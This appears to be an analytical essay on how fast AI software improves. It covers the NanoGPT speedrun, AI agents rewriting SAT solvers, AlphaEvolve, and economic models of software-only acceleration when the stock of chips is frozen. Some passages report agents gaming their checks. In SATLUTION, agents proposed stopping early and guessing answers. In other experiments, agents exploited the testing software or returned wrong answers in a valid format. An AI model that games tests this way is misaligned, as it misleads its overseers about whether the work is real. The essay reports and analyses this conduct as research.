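The fast start came largely from old ideas. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the 77 records that 36 contributors had set by March 2026. Ideas imported from elsewhere account for a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas for 3.0 and newly invented ideas for 1.6. The invented ideas therefore gave a gain of about 29% a year over those 22 months. CPLEX 6.5 had made a similar jump from old ideas in 1998. A second speedrun, for a model that makes predictions from tables, also improved quickly from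 an unoptimised baseline. *Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining* (2026) reports an 81-fold speed-up on a single graphics processor.

Early records came mostly from changing the network's design. Contestants then turned to its attention mechanism, the part that draws on earlier words, and to sharing the work between chips. More recently they have improved the optimizer, which is the rule for adjusting the weights, and the low-level code that runs on each chip. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 changes from 2025 with rough estimates of the time each saved. Changes to the learning method saved about 19 seconds in total, and pure engineering saved about 9. For example, varying how much earlier text the model draws on saved about 4 seconds, and loading data in the background saved about 1.5.

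These times also include savings that would not show up in a count of operations. But *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* used AI systems to estimate the number of operations in each record run and found that it fell about as fast as the training time, so the speedrun is roughly comparable with the estimates based on FLOP.

Some of the gains carried over to much larger models. Muon, an optimizer introduced in the third record, later helped to train GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2, two large Chinese models, according to 4o4-ai's *Evidence on AI R&D progress from NanoGPT*. Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy as saying that nanochat, his project that adopted many of the speedrun's improvements, could train a model better than the largest GPT-2, which has about 1.6 billion parameters, for $73 in three hours. OpenAI's original training run cost about $43,000 in 2019. The cost fell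 2.5-fold a year, partly because chips became cheaper and faster.

The speedrun doesn't measure how most of its changes would perform at the largest scales. It selects for changes that help a small model reach one particular loss, so it would exclude a method that helps only with a large compute budget.

### Records by AI agents

Between late 2025 and early 2026, four records were credited jointly to a human and an AI agent, a system that writes and runs code on its own. METR judged the agents' contributions relatively shallow. Wang (2026) reported that in June 2026 the company Recursive used AI to lower the record from 79.7 seconds to 77.34, a cut of 3%. METR's *Expenditure horizon* (2026) estimates, very roughly, that each further 1% cut costs $2,500 in human labour, so people might have achieved the same result for about $7,500 in labour, plus computing costs.

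The AI company Prime Intellect tested agents on an offshoot of the contest that focuses on the optimizer and counts training steps instead of seconds. In May 2026 its agents reached the target in 2,930 steps, against 2,990 for the human record. This 2% improvement took about 10,000 training runs and 14,000 chip-hours on H200s. At $3 per chip-hour, the price Karpathy's figures imply for the slightly older H100, the computation would cost about $42,000. The agents were good at tuning settings and combining known methods, but they struggled to think of new ones and needed new human records to keep improving.

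Newer models did better in Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, which covers 153 autonomous runs by 18 models. Anthropic's Fable 5 had the best result, 2,726 training steps, which is 9% below the human record of May. Its best result after the first 24 hours was 3,010 steps, and it worked for almost nine days in all.

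## Experiments in which AI agents improve software on fixed machines

In the NanoGPT speedrun, AI agents worked on AI software. Researchers have run similar experiments in older fields, where decades of human progress provide a comparison. SAT solving suits these experiments well because a computer can both time a solver and check its answers. If the solver answers "satisfiable", the checker substitutes the solver's values into the formula. If it answers "unsatisfiable", it must write a proof, which a separate program verifies.

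### SATLUTION

In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), mostly at NVIDIA, had agents rewrite whole SAT solvers. Their system, SATLUTION, started with the code of five strong solvers from the 2024 competition. In each of about 70 cycles, one of Anthropic's Claude models planned a change and another edited the code. The new version had to compile, handle 115 easy formulas and give correct answers on harder ones. If it passed, it ran on all 400 instances from 2024, for up to 5,000 seconds each, on a cluster of 800 machines. The agents used the results to plan the next change.

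The team then tested the best versions on the 2025 competition instances, which the agents had not used, and reran that year's two leading solvers on the same hardware.

| Solver | Solved in the official competition | Solved in the NVIDIA team's runs |
|---|---|---|
| Best SATLUTION version | – | 347 |
| AE-Kissat-MAB (winner) | 327 | 334 |
| Kissat-public (runner-up) | 321 | 331 |

SATLUTION solved 16 more instances than Kissat-public. Between 2020 and 2024, Kissat gained about 6 instances a year on the 2022 set and 18 a year on the 2023 set, so the lead equals roughly one to three years of work by Kissat's developers, though the sets differ in difficulty. If SATLUTION's team picked its best versions by their 2025 scores, the lead is somewhat exaggerated.

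No outside group has checked these results. Yu and colleagues write as if SATLUTION had beaten the other solvers in the official competition, but it isn't listed in the results that Codel and colleagues published. Its code is also closed, so others can't easily repeat the test.

The search used about 90,000 processor-hours, or ten core-years, plus $1,938 in language model fees. The processor time would cost $9,000 to $13,500 at cloud prices, so testing accounted for more than four fifths of the total cost. Ten core-years in a matter of weeks is a lot for SAT research, where running the full set 100 times takes at most six core-years. In chess, 10,000 Fishtest cores provide that much computing in nine hours.

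The agents improved quickly in the first five to ten cycles, partly by combining the strengths of the five original solvers. Later gains were smaller, and the agents needed about 50 cycles to overtake the 2025 winner on the 2024 instances.

People also did more than the word "autonomous" suggests. They wrote the testing software and an initial set of rules for the agents. In a trial of 20 cycles without those rules, 7 versions failed and 8 were much slower than before. Some of the agents' ideas amounted to cheating, such as stopping early and guessing that a formula was satisfiable. Even with the rules, the agents often got stuck when they ran fully automatically. People dealt with crashes and wrong answers, and in the later stages they chose the broad strategy because the agents knew too little about SAT to come up with good ideas. The cost estimate of under $20,000 excludes all this human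 work.

### AI-written solvers in the competitions

Language models also helped build AE-Kissat-MAB, the 2025 winner, although Yu and colleagues describe the solvers they beat as human-designed. Hang Ding, Mao Luo and their co-workers built it using the method in *A Self-Optimizing Framework for SAT Solvers via Population Evolution*. They used DeepSeek-R1 to analyse strategies, ChatGPT-4.5 to propose new ones and Claude 3.7 to write the code. They started from a recent version of Kissat and added a technique from earlier, human-made solvers that learns during a run which rule for choosing variables works better.

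Unlike SATLUTION's result, this one has an outside check, but the gain was small. In the official results, AE-Kissat-MAB solved 173 satisfiable and 154 unsatisfiable instances, compared with 163 and 158 for Kissat-public. The competition ranks solvers by a score that also rewards speed, and AE-Kissat-MAB was much faster on satisfiable instances. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the language models, because the older technique may have contributed too.

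In *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) had agents write a new solver for each of 189 families of formulas instead of improving a general solver. Human developers have rarely had time to do this. Each family comes from a single source or type of problem. One encodes the question of whether a given number of rooks fits on a chessboard. The specialised solver detects the puzzle behind the formula and shows by counting that there are more rooks than rows, while a general solver works only with the clauses and may search for a very long time.

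For each family, the agent (OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol) received 80% of the formulas and had up to two hours of working time and ten rounds of outside testing. The team ran the finished solver on the other 20%, with one virtual processor core, 8 gigabytes of memory and ten minutes per formula. They compared it with whichever of the last four competition winners did best on that family's training formulas. The score was the average solving time, with each failure counted as 20 minutes.

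| | Solving time only | Including time to check the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average improvement in score | 12-fold | 5-fold |
| Families with at least a 100-fold improvement | 27% | 14% |
| Families on which the specialist matched or beat the best winner | 64% | 64% |

These factors depend on the penalty for failure, as they did for MILP solvers. On one family of formulas, the improvement was about 323,000-fold. If the general solver failed on every formula in that family, its score was 1,200 seconds and the specialist's was about 4 milliseconds. The true speed-up could then be half as large, if the general solver would have finished just after the ten-minute limit, or far larger, if it would have needed much more time.

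The baseline was strong, and Green and colleagues did more than most to guard against overfitting and cheating. The typical solver scored only 1% worse on the unseen formulas than on the training ones. The team read every agent's record, found seven runs that had broken the rules, and repeated them. But the unseen formulas came from the same families as the training ones. Even so, in one family the specialist scored 10,000 times worse than the general solver because of a single formula whose variables had been renamed and clauses reordered. The training set contained no such formula. In simulated use inside five real systems, specialists beat the existing software in only two.

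Writing a specialist solver took an hour and a half and cost $37 on average. The first version, after 28 minutes and $11, was 1.7 times better than the general solvers, and the last was 4.4 times better. These average gains cover all three proof formats that the team tried, so they are lower than the gains from the best solver for each family. After the first version, the gain per dollar, measured in doublings, fell by only a little under a third. The choice of family affected the gain far more than the amount spent did.

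The specialists contained no new algorithms. The agents applied known techniques to problems where hiring a programmer would not have been worth the cost, and this may be the clearest example so far of what abundant labour adds on fixed hardware. Records of general solvers don't include such gains. Unlike a better general method, a specialist is useful only to someone with many similar formulas. In Green and colleagues' simulations, writing one was the best choice for most families only when there were more than about 2,000 formulas to solve.

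They also combined over a hundred early specialists into a general solver, which won the "SAT track" of the 2026 competition. That track seems to be the ranking for satisfiable formulas, because they list a different solver as the overall winner.

A weaker baseline can make AI-written solvers look much better. *AutoSAT*, which used language models to rewrite a solver's rules of thumb, beat MiniSat on 12 of 19 sets of formulas but Kissat on only 4. MiniSat dates from the 2000s, so human developers had already made much of the apparent progress on the sets where *AutoSAT* beat only MiniSat. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) concludes that work in this area remains vulnerable to overfitting and calls for tests on more varied problems.

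### AlphaEvolve in Google's data centres

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, improves shorter pieces of code. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that it keeps a collection of programs for a given task. A language model modifies some of the better ones, and an evaluator, normally supplied by the user, scores the results. The best new programs join the collection, and the cycle repeats. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists uses including scheduling work in data centres, speeding up matrix multiplication, designing circuits and improving compiler-generated code.

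Google put some of the results into use, so their value outside the test is at least partly known. AlphaEvolve's developers report that a scheduling rule it found recovers, on average, 0.7% of Google's computing capacity worldwide. On a frozen stock of chips, that is like a one-time addition of 0.7% more machines.

They also reported that AlphaEvolve made a matrix-multiplication kernel 23% faster. (A kernel is a small routine that runs on an AI chip.) This cut the training time of Gemini, Google's main language model, by only 1%. A 23% speedup saves about 19% of a routine's running time, so the kernel must have accounted for about 5% of training time. Even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved only that 5%. Large gains on parts of a program can therefore produce small gains overall, unless agents can improve most of the parts.

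AlphaEvolve sped up one attention routine by about 32%, starting from code that a compiler had already optimised. Under Proebsting's law, better compilers make programs 4% faster each year, so they would take seven years to produce the same speedup. However, the law describes typical programs, not a single routine.

The best-known result is a method AlphaEvolve found for multiplying two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, compared with 49 when Strassen's 1969 method is applied twice. Anyone can check the new method by algebra. A program can repeatedly split larger matrices into 4×4 grids of blocks, and the saving grows with each split. For matrices with 1,024 rows, which take five splits, the new method needs (48/49)⁵ as many multiplications as Strassen's, a saving of about 10%. This figure excludes additions and the time needed to move data, which often matter more in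 practice.

The production figures come from Google alone, which did not publish the total computation behind them. Yu and colleagues' comparison with SATLUTION describes thousands of samples from a language model and hours of parallel testing on AI chips. Others have reproduced the method with some success. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source version, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmark problems, but those problems do not test the savings in Google's data centres.

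Human labour remained important here too. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who worked over many months to find constraints and scores that would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. It also notes that users typically start the search from a naive program, so improvement over the starting point is a poor measure of progress. The improvement to Google's kernel is a better measure, because engineers had already optimised that kernel.

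### Anthropic's training-code task

Anthropic gives each new model the same test. It provides code that trains a small AI model and asks the new model to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. The new model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports an average speed-up of about 3 times for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and about 52 times for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The company estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to achieve a 4-times speed-up.

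The factor of 52 depends heavily on how slow the original code was, as Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote. Anthropic therefore warns against reading the result as a speed-up of its real training runs and recommends comparing models with one another and with people. The first 15-fold gain in the NanoGPT speedrun came largely from old ideas, which shows how much room for improvement such code can have.

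This comparison is more informative because everyone starts from the same code, but the gap still depends on how much that code can be improved. If the original code could have been improved at most sixfold, Mythos Preview could not have beaten Opus 4 by a factor of 17, however much better it was. The human figure is also the time needed to reach a modest target, so we can infer little from it about how much a person would improve the code in a month.

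The most important missing number is how much computing the search used. Anthropic doesn't disclose how many versions each model tried, how long it worked, or what hardware it used. A model that runs thousands of tests may find a faster program than a person who runs twenty, and on a frozen stock of chips those tests would compete with other research for computing time. The published averages also don't show whether any one model stopped making progress when given more time.

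All of these figures come from the company that makes the models. Reusing the task for every release could also lead developers to train later models on similar problems. I see no reason to doubt that the models improved a great deal at this kind of work, but the evidence supports a ranking of them better than it supports any particular factor.

### Programs written from scratch

Chess programmers have used language models to write new engines. In *Sable 1.6*, Hogarth (2026) announced an engine whose code Claude wrote in about a week under his direction. He designed the approach, and he generated the data, trained the neural network and tested the engine on his own machines. By his account, it plays at about 3,200 on CCRL's rating scale. That is roughly 100 points below the rating hippke used for Stockfish 8, from 2016, and perhaps 450 to 600 below Stockfish 18.

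In *Rexigon chess*, silentshark describes an engine built with the older Claude 3.5 that reached a rating of about 2,400 with an evaluation formula borrowed from another program. Sable scores positions with a neural network, which is much stronger than a simple formula, so better language models explain only part of the difference between the two engines. In *YATT*, a forum thread on AI and chess programming, Matovic calls the present a "Centaur phase", in which people and AI systems write engines together, and does not say when agents will be able to write them alone.

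Writing a good chess engine is much easier now than it was for the pioneers, because the main ideas are public. Improving Stockfish would be a better test of research ability, because a successful change has to beat a program that people have tuned for years. Confirming a small gain takes as many test games for an agent's change as for a person's.

In a similar experiment, a coding agent used research papers to build CoreForge, a program for solving MaxSAT, an optimisation problem related to both SAT and MILP. *Can LLMs Build a MaxSAT Solver from Papers?* (2026) reports that CoreForge outperformed several established solvers on a subset of competition problems but was not yet competitive with the best. The researchers mostly did not read the code and relied on tests, which found errors during development but no wrong answers in the final versions. Like Green and colleagues' specialists, the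 agent was good at applying published methods.

### Tasks without a fast, reliable score

In all these experiments, a program could score each attempt, usually within minutes or hours. Agents can then try many ideas and keep whatever works, even if their judgement is poor. The scoring also has to be hard to cheat. Green and colleagues cite cases in which agents exploited the testing software or replaced a complete search with an approximation that returned wrong answers in the right format. In the SATLUTION experiment, people built the checks that prevented this, and Yu and colleagues regard writing such checks as an important unsolved task for agents.

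Agents also tend to improve whatever the score rewards. For the first 33 cycles, the SATLUTION team withheld the competition's time-based score to keep the agents from tuning the solver to it. The agents saw mainly the number of solved instances and concentrated on unsatisfiable formulas. Once their feedback included the time-based score, they shifted to satisfiable ones.

Anthropic has tested agents on the more open-ended problem of whether a weak AI model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The aim was to close the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of this gap in about a week. Claude-based agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computation. The agents designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The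 agents' result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models, so it is only partial evidence of progress at that scale.

Much AI research has the same difficulty. One full test of a SATLUTION version takes at most 556 processor-hours, which costs $55 to $85 at the prices Yu and colleagues assume. Testing a training method that helps only in large models costs more. The SAT tests also ran on ordinary processors, so unlike most AI experiments, they did not use chips that could have run the language models that wrote the code.

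These experiments also don't measure the returns to research, r. Measuring r would require varying the amount of research labour, holding the computation for tests fixed, and following progress through several doublings of efficiency. A single large gain can come from old ideas that nobody had yet applied, as CPLEX's did in 1998. SATLUTION's slowing progress and the Prime Intellect agents' need for new human records suggest that the supply of such ideas can run low, at least for the models of the time.

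## Models of AI progress with a frozen stock of chips

Export controls, an international agreement, or shortages of power or money could stop the stock of AI chips from growing. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a press report cited by Cunningham and colleagues. Researchers could still improve the software that runs on existing chips, and AI systems might by then supply far more research labour than people do now. The effect of a freeze on progress depends on how much that labour could achieve without more computation for experiments.

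The growth model described earlier has only one research input, so it leaves out computing, which takes roughly two thirds of AI companies' research spending.

### Labour and experimental compute

Let L be research labour, human or artificial, and K the computation available for experiments. Economists often combine two inputs like this:

research input = [αL^ρ + (1 − α)K^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The weight α describes how much labour contributes relative to compute. The exponent ρ determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which measures how easily one input can replace the other. This combined input takes the place of L in the growth equation:

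growth rate of S = a × (research input)^λ × S^(−β)

Suppose L and K both equal 1 today, α is 0.5, and K stays fixed. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and the formula becomes 2/(1/L + 1). Research input then stays below 2 however large L becomes. If σ is 1, the formula becomes √L, so a hundredfold rise in labour gives a tenfold rise in research input.

| Labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
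| 2 times | 1.33 | 1.39 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10 times | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 5.3 | 10 | 30 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 16 | no limit | no limit |

An elasticity below 1 puts a ceiling on research input, but the ceiling can be high, and it also depends on α. If labour's weight is one third, in line with AI companies' spending, the two ceilings in the last row fall to 1.5 and 5.

With constant research input, software keeps improving, but more and more slowly if ideas get harder to find. Suppose λ and β are both 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. The second takes two years and the third takes four, and after ten years software is 11 times as efficient as at the start. If research input were twice as high throughout, software would be 21 times as efficient, which is less than one further doubling.

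When AI systems do the research, their number grows with software efficiency, because the same chips can run more of them. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu work out when this feedback makes growth speed up without end. In terms of r, the returns to research, their conditions are:

| Elasticity of substitution | Condition |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | r above 1 |
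| Exactly 1 | α × r above 1 |
| Below 1 | β below 0 |

In the middle case, r must exceed 2 if α is one half and 3 if α is one third. In the last case, ideas would have to get easier to find as software improved. A constant number of human researchers could then also produce ever faster progress, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

These conditions concern the long run. With an elasticity of 0.8, abundant labour could still make progress several times faster for a while, which would be a large change if it lasted a few years.

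### The case that software alone could accelerate

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, estimate about a 50% chance that software improvements alone would sustain accelerating progress, leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles. They start from Erdil and colleagues' values of r, which range from 0.8 for chess to 3.5 for SAT solving.

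Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) then adjusts these values for two things they omit. First, better AI software makes systems more capable, as well as letting them use less compute to run, and a more capable researcher may be worth several ordinary ones. The paper therefore counts any improvement as a doubling of software if it helps research as much as running twice as many copies would, which raises r. Second, the supply of compute for experiments is limited, which lowers r. After both adjustments, the paper estimates r at 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Eth and Davidson (2025) consider 0.5 to 2 reasonable for today.

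The first adjustment seems right in principle, but we can't estimate its size from the older fields, because making a SAT solver faster doesn't make it better at SAT research. The values from those fields are also weak starting points, because researchers' computers improved over the same period, so some of the gain credited to people came from better machines.

A commenter on Davidson and Houlden's article worried that readers would mistake the formal presentation for evidence that the estimates constrain the forecast. The worry is fair, because the range for r runs from 0.4, where progress fades quickly, to 3.6, where it explodes. This range is centred near 1 and supports a probability near 50% mostly because it rules out so little.

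Freezing the stock of chips would remove two other feedback loops that Davidson and colleagues consider more likely than the software loop to produce acceleration. They give a 65% chance that AI-designed improvements to chips would be enough on their own, and an 80% chance that AI-run production of more chips would be. They give about 90% for all three loops together.

### How far software could improve

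Physical limits must eventually push r below 1, but the distance to them matters more when r starts high. In the earlier example with r at 1.5, the first thousandfold improvement took 4.4 years and the next would take only five months, so the limit would determine how far software went but have little effect on when it got there. With r at 0.8, the first thousandfold improvement took almost 25 years, so a distant limit would hardly matter.

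Some parts of AI software have limits that are easy to calculate. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a kernel that uses 50% of a chip's capacity, which can become at most twice as fast on that chip. They also show how one part can limit overall progress. If two processes each account for half of the computation and AI systems can improve only one of them, overall efficiency can at most double, even if that process ends up needing no computation at all. Progress would speed up and then stall, a pattern Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt", unless AI systems learned to improve the other process too.

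Any estimate of how much further AI software as a whole can improve is a guess, because no one knows the minimum computation that a general learning system needs. The maximum-subarray problem has a proven minimum, and researchers reached it within five years. A long pause in progress is much weaker evidence of a limit than a proof is. LP methods seemed to have stopped improving after 2004, but developers later found substantial gains in the old methods and in new ones for graphics processors.

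### The case that experiments are the bottleneck

Sceptics of a software-only acceleration argue that researchers must eventually test their ideas in experiments that take a lot of computation. A million AI researchers might propose a million changes to a training method, but if there are only enough chips to test a thousand, the other proposals add little.

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity of substitution directly. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, 27 observations in all, each covering one company in one year. If companies choose the cheapest mix of inputs, then

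ln(K/L) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

so σ can be read off from how strongly companies shifted towards compute as it became cheaper relative to staff. The estimate was 2.58. Labour and compute would then be good substitutes, and r above 1 would be enough for acceleration.

Their second version measures compute by how many experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models. As those models grew, each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, but companies kept paying for them. This version gives an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is worthless without extra experiments.

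The data are too weak to show which of these answers is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate for the same company and year, which implies that experiments used nine times as much compute as final training runs. An error in the assumed ratio would affect the elasticity if the true ratio changed over time, but not if it stayed constant.

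The assumption that research compute is a fixed fraction of training compute is especially damaging to the second version, because its regression also controls for training compute. The same number therefore appears on both sides of the equation, and the estimated elasticity depends only on how the companies' headcounts, which include sales and operations staff, moved with relative prices. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong.

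Neither version covers the conditions of a freeze. From 2014 to 2024, compute became cheaper and more plentiful relative to researchers. If chips were frozen and AI labour became abundant, the ratio of compute to research labour would fall a long way, and the formula assumes the elasticity would stay the same.

### Ways around the bottleneck

Researchers could run smaller experiments. If a run at a thousandth of full size reliably predicted the result at full size, the same chips would support a thousand times as many tests. Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed gain like this doesn't change the long-run condition for acceleration. The condition would change if AI researchers kept getting better at extrapolating from small runs. Barnett's study suggests that small experiments are often enough to find a new method, though not necessarily to confirm that it works in large models.

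Researchers could also choose their experiments better. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which its Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. But the gains from better judgement are limited. If one experiment in ten currently produces something useful, choosing perfectly among the same kinds of experiments would raise the yield at most tenfold. To go beyond that, researchers would need ideas with larger effects.

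The most important reply is that better software reduces the computation each experiment needs. If training becomes twice as efficient, researchers can train a model of a given ability with half the computation, and so run twice as many such experiments. K would then grow with software efficiency even with a fixed number of chips. Since AI labour grows at the same rate, research input doubles whenever efficiency doubles, whatever the elasticity of substitution. The condition for acceleration is again that r exceeds 1.

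This works only if researchers can learn what they need from models of a given ability. If they have to test each idea near the size of the largest model their chips can train, efficiency gains improve that model but don't reduce the compute each test takes. On a frozen stock, researchers could keep running these tests at the same rate. That is still better than in recent years, when the largest models kept growing and each full-size test took more compute.

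AI systems doing research would also compete with experiments for the same chips. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI announced in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI systems had grown 100-fold in six months. With a frozen stock of chips, a company couldn't increase its AI labour a hundredfold without giving up some experiments, at least until software improved.

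Compute may not be the only bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues cite Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), among others, for the view that capabilities could stall for lack of good data. AI systems could ease this shortage by building training environments, but running those environments would take compute.

### A threshold that companies could measure

Cunningham and colleagues avoid having to settle how labour and compute combine. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues with no growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs, which is the situation after a freeze. It occurs if the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

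- the returns to research, r, with labour and compute counted together
- the percentage by which research effort rises when AI capability rises by 1%
- the percentage by which capability rises when software efficiency rises by 1%

They set r to 1, assuming that training efficiency and research input have both tripled each year. They measure capability as the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests, so one extra point multiplies capability by about 2.7. They estimate the third number at about 6.5 from the relation between training compute and index scores. The second must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each additional point on the index would have to make AI research about 15% more productive.

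Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Anthropic's staff estimated in a survey that using Claude made them about four times as productive. Even if that estimate is right and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave them no benefit, productivity rose by only 9% per point, which is below the threshold. It would have had to rise nearly twelvefold over the 16 points to meet it.

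The conclusion is sensitive to the estimate of software progress. If training efficiency has grown tenfold a year, the highest rate they list, and research input only threefold, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point. The fourfold gain would then meet the threshold, but a twofold gain, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, would give about 4% per point and remain below it. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, partly because people's own work is only one of the inputs to research. They also think the effect per point has been rising, so an average since early 2025 may understate the current value.

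Some evidence suggests that AI labour reaches diminishing returns quickly. In METR's tests on the NanoGPT speedrun, agents found cheap improvements early, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Spending on human labour kept producing gains for longer. If more capable agents behave the same way, a large supply of them would soon use up the easy improvements.

Research might also speed up less than proportionally to the number of AI researchers, because some work can't be done in parallel. In the growth equation, this corresponds to λ below 1. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) lists a July 2026 report on this point by Phil Trammell of Epoch AI. According to the report's title, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity even after AI systems take over research and development.

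*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) instead looks at the tasks that only humans can do. In its model, better technology has two separate effects. It lets each unit of compute supply more AI research, and it shrinks the share of tasks reserved for people. The tasks complement one another, so the remaining human ones can slow research as a whole. For example, if research needed its tasks in strictly fixed proportions and people still had to do a tenth of the work, unlimited AI labour could raise output at most tenfold. The paper deliberately leaves out shortages of training and experimental compute, so its conditions for acceleration don't show what would happen if a freeze made those shortages severe.

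### Why software and hardware gained at similar rates

A less direct argument that a freeze would slow software comes from the older fields. In several of them, software and hardware contributed roughly equal gains.

| | Doublings from software | Doublings from hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Linear programming, 1988–2004 | 11.7 | 10.6 |
| Linear programming, 2001–2020 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| MILP, 2001–2020 | 5.6 | 4.3 |
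| Stockfish, 2013–2021 | 5 | 3 |

If the two were independent, this would be a surprising coincidence. A natural explanation is that faster hardware let researchers test more ideas. It could also have made some methods practical that were useless on slower machines.

In the growth model's steady state, software grows r times as fast as research input. If computing for tests is the main input and r is close to 1, software and hardware improve at about the same rate. If people are the main input, the two rates would match only by coincidence. In SAT, the number of authors grew 9% a year, and hardware improved about 41% a year. Counting authors as the input gives an r of about 4, while counting hardware gives 1, so a high r for SAT might reflect better computers more than productive researchers. The estimate of 1 is partly circular, because Erdil and colleagues inferred the rate of software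 progress from the rate for hardware.

But hardware and software gains match less closely than this short list suggests. Nearly half of Sherry and Thompson's algorithm families improved little or not at all, compilers sped up programs far less than chips did, and LP software barely improved for a decade after 2004 although chips continued to get faster. People are also more likely to discuss cases where hardware and software contributed similar amounts than cases where one contributed almost nothing. The similar totals alone are therefore weak evidence that hardware progress drove software progress.

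How the gains arose shows more directly that hardware enabled some software progress, though the proportion varied a great deal between fields. Stockfish's developers needed huge numbers of test games, and new SAT solvers gained far more on the new machine than on the old one. But much of CPLEX's jump in 1998 came from theory that had gone unused for up to forty years.

The effect of a freeze depends on how hardware helped software progress. Methods that work equally well at any scale would keep raising capability, but methods that need large machines would help only until researchers had made full use of existing machines. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula, in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. If T stays at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising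 A above 100 adds nothing.

They also reply to this pessimistic case. Researchers may have discovered methods for large computing budgets because their budgets were growing. They had little reason to look for methods that would help only on machines too large to build, and they could not have tested them. After a freeze, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that get more out of a fixed amount of computation, as university laboratories already do to some extent. The bias of past progress towards large scales might then disappear, although equally good ideas may not exist at smaller scales.

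### What a freeze would do

A rough calculation shows how much software progress after the freeze depends on the elasticity of substitution. Suppose software efficiency and research input both tripled each year before the freeze, so that r is 1. Let λ be 1 and labour's weight one third. At the freeze, AI systems multiply research labour by 100, and their number then grows with software efficiency. The table gives software efficiency relative to its level at the freeze.

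| | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No freeze, trend continues | 3 | 27 | 59,000 |
| Freeze, constant human labour | 2.1 | 4.3 | 12 |
| Freeze, abundant AI labour, σ = 0.5 | 2.6 | 5.9 | 17 |
| Freeze, abundant AI labour, σ = 1 | 9.2 | 37 | 207 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, abundant labour hardly makes up for the freeze. With an elasticity of 1, software stays ahead of the old trend for about three and a half years and then falls behind. In both cases progress continues but slows. With an elasticity of 2, the same formula gives a gain of more than 300,000-fold in the first year, which would run into limits that the formula ignores.

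The calculation's simplifications could change the results in either direction. It assumes that AI labour takes no chips away from experiments, that researchers don't duplicate one another's work, and that gains in training efficiency let the chips run proportionally more researchers. On the other hand, it leaves out the effects of more capable researchers and of experiments that need less compute. If better software reduced the compute per experiment proportionally, progress would no longer slow down even with an elasticity of 0.5.

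The first row is also unrealistic. Companies can't triple their research input every year for a decade, so software progress would probably slow down even without a freeze.

### Evidence that could settle the question

*How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* proposes two matches that would show how much of a software gain needs a large machine to run on. Christiano would have liked the modern engine on the small machine to come from a team still working on such machines. That would remove one source of bias, but the team could still test its engine on thousands of fast processors. To find out whether hardware helped people discover the improvements, researchers would also have to limit the compute used in development. For example, they could give two similar teams the same old program, restrict one to a few test machines, and compare their progress over several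 doublings of efficiency.

Changes in the pace of hardware progress offer another test of whether hardware drives software progress. If it does, software progress should slow some years after hardware progress does, and fields with fast-growing test computation should improve faster than fields without it. If the similar rates are a coincidence, a hardware slowdown should not affect software progress. Researchers would need yearly records of test computation to check this, and few fields other than computer chess have them.

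For AI itself, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute. Since this would be expensive, they propose varying AI labour instead of human labour. A still cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

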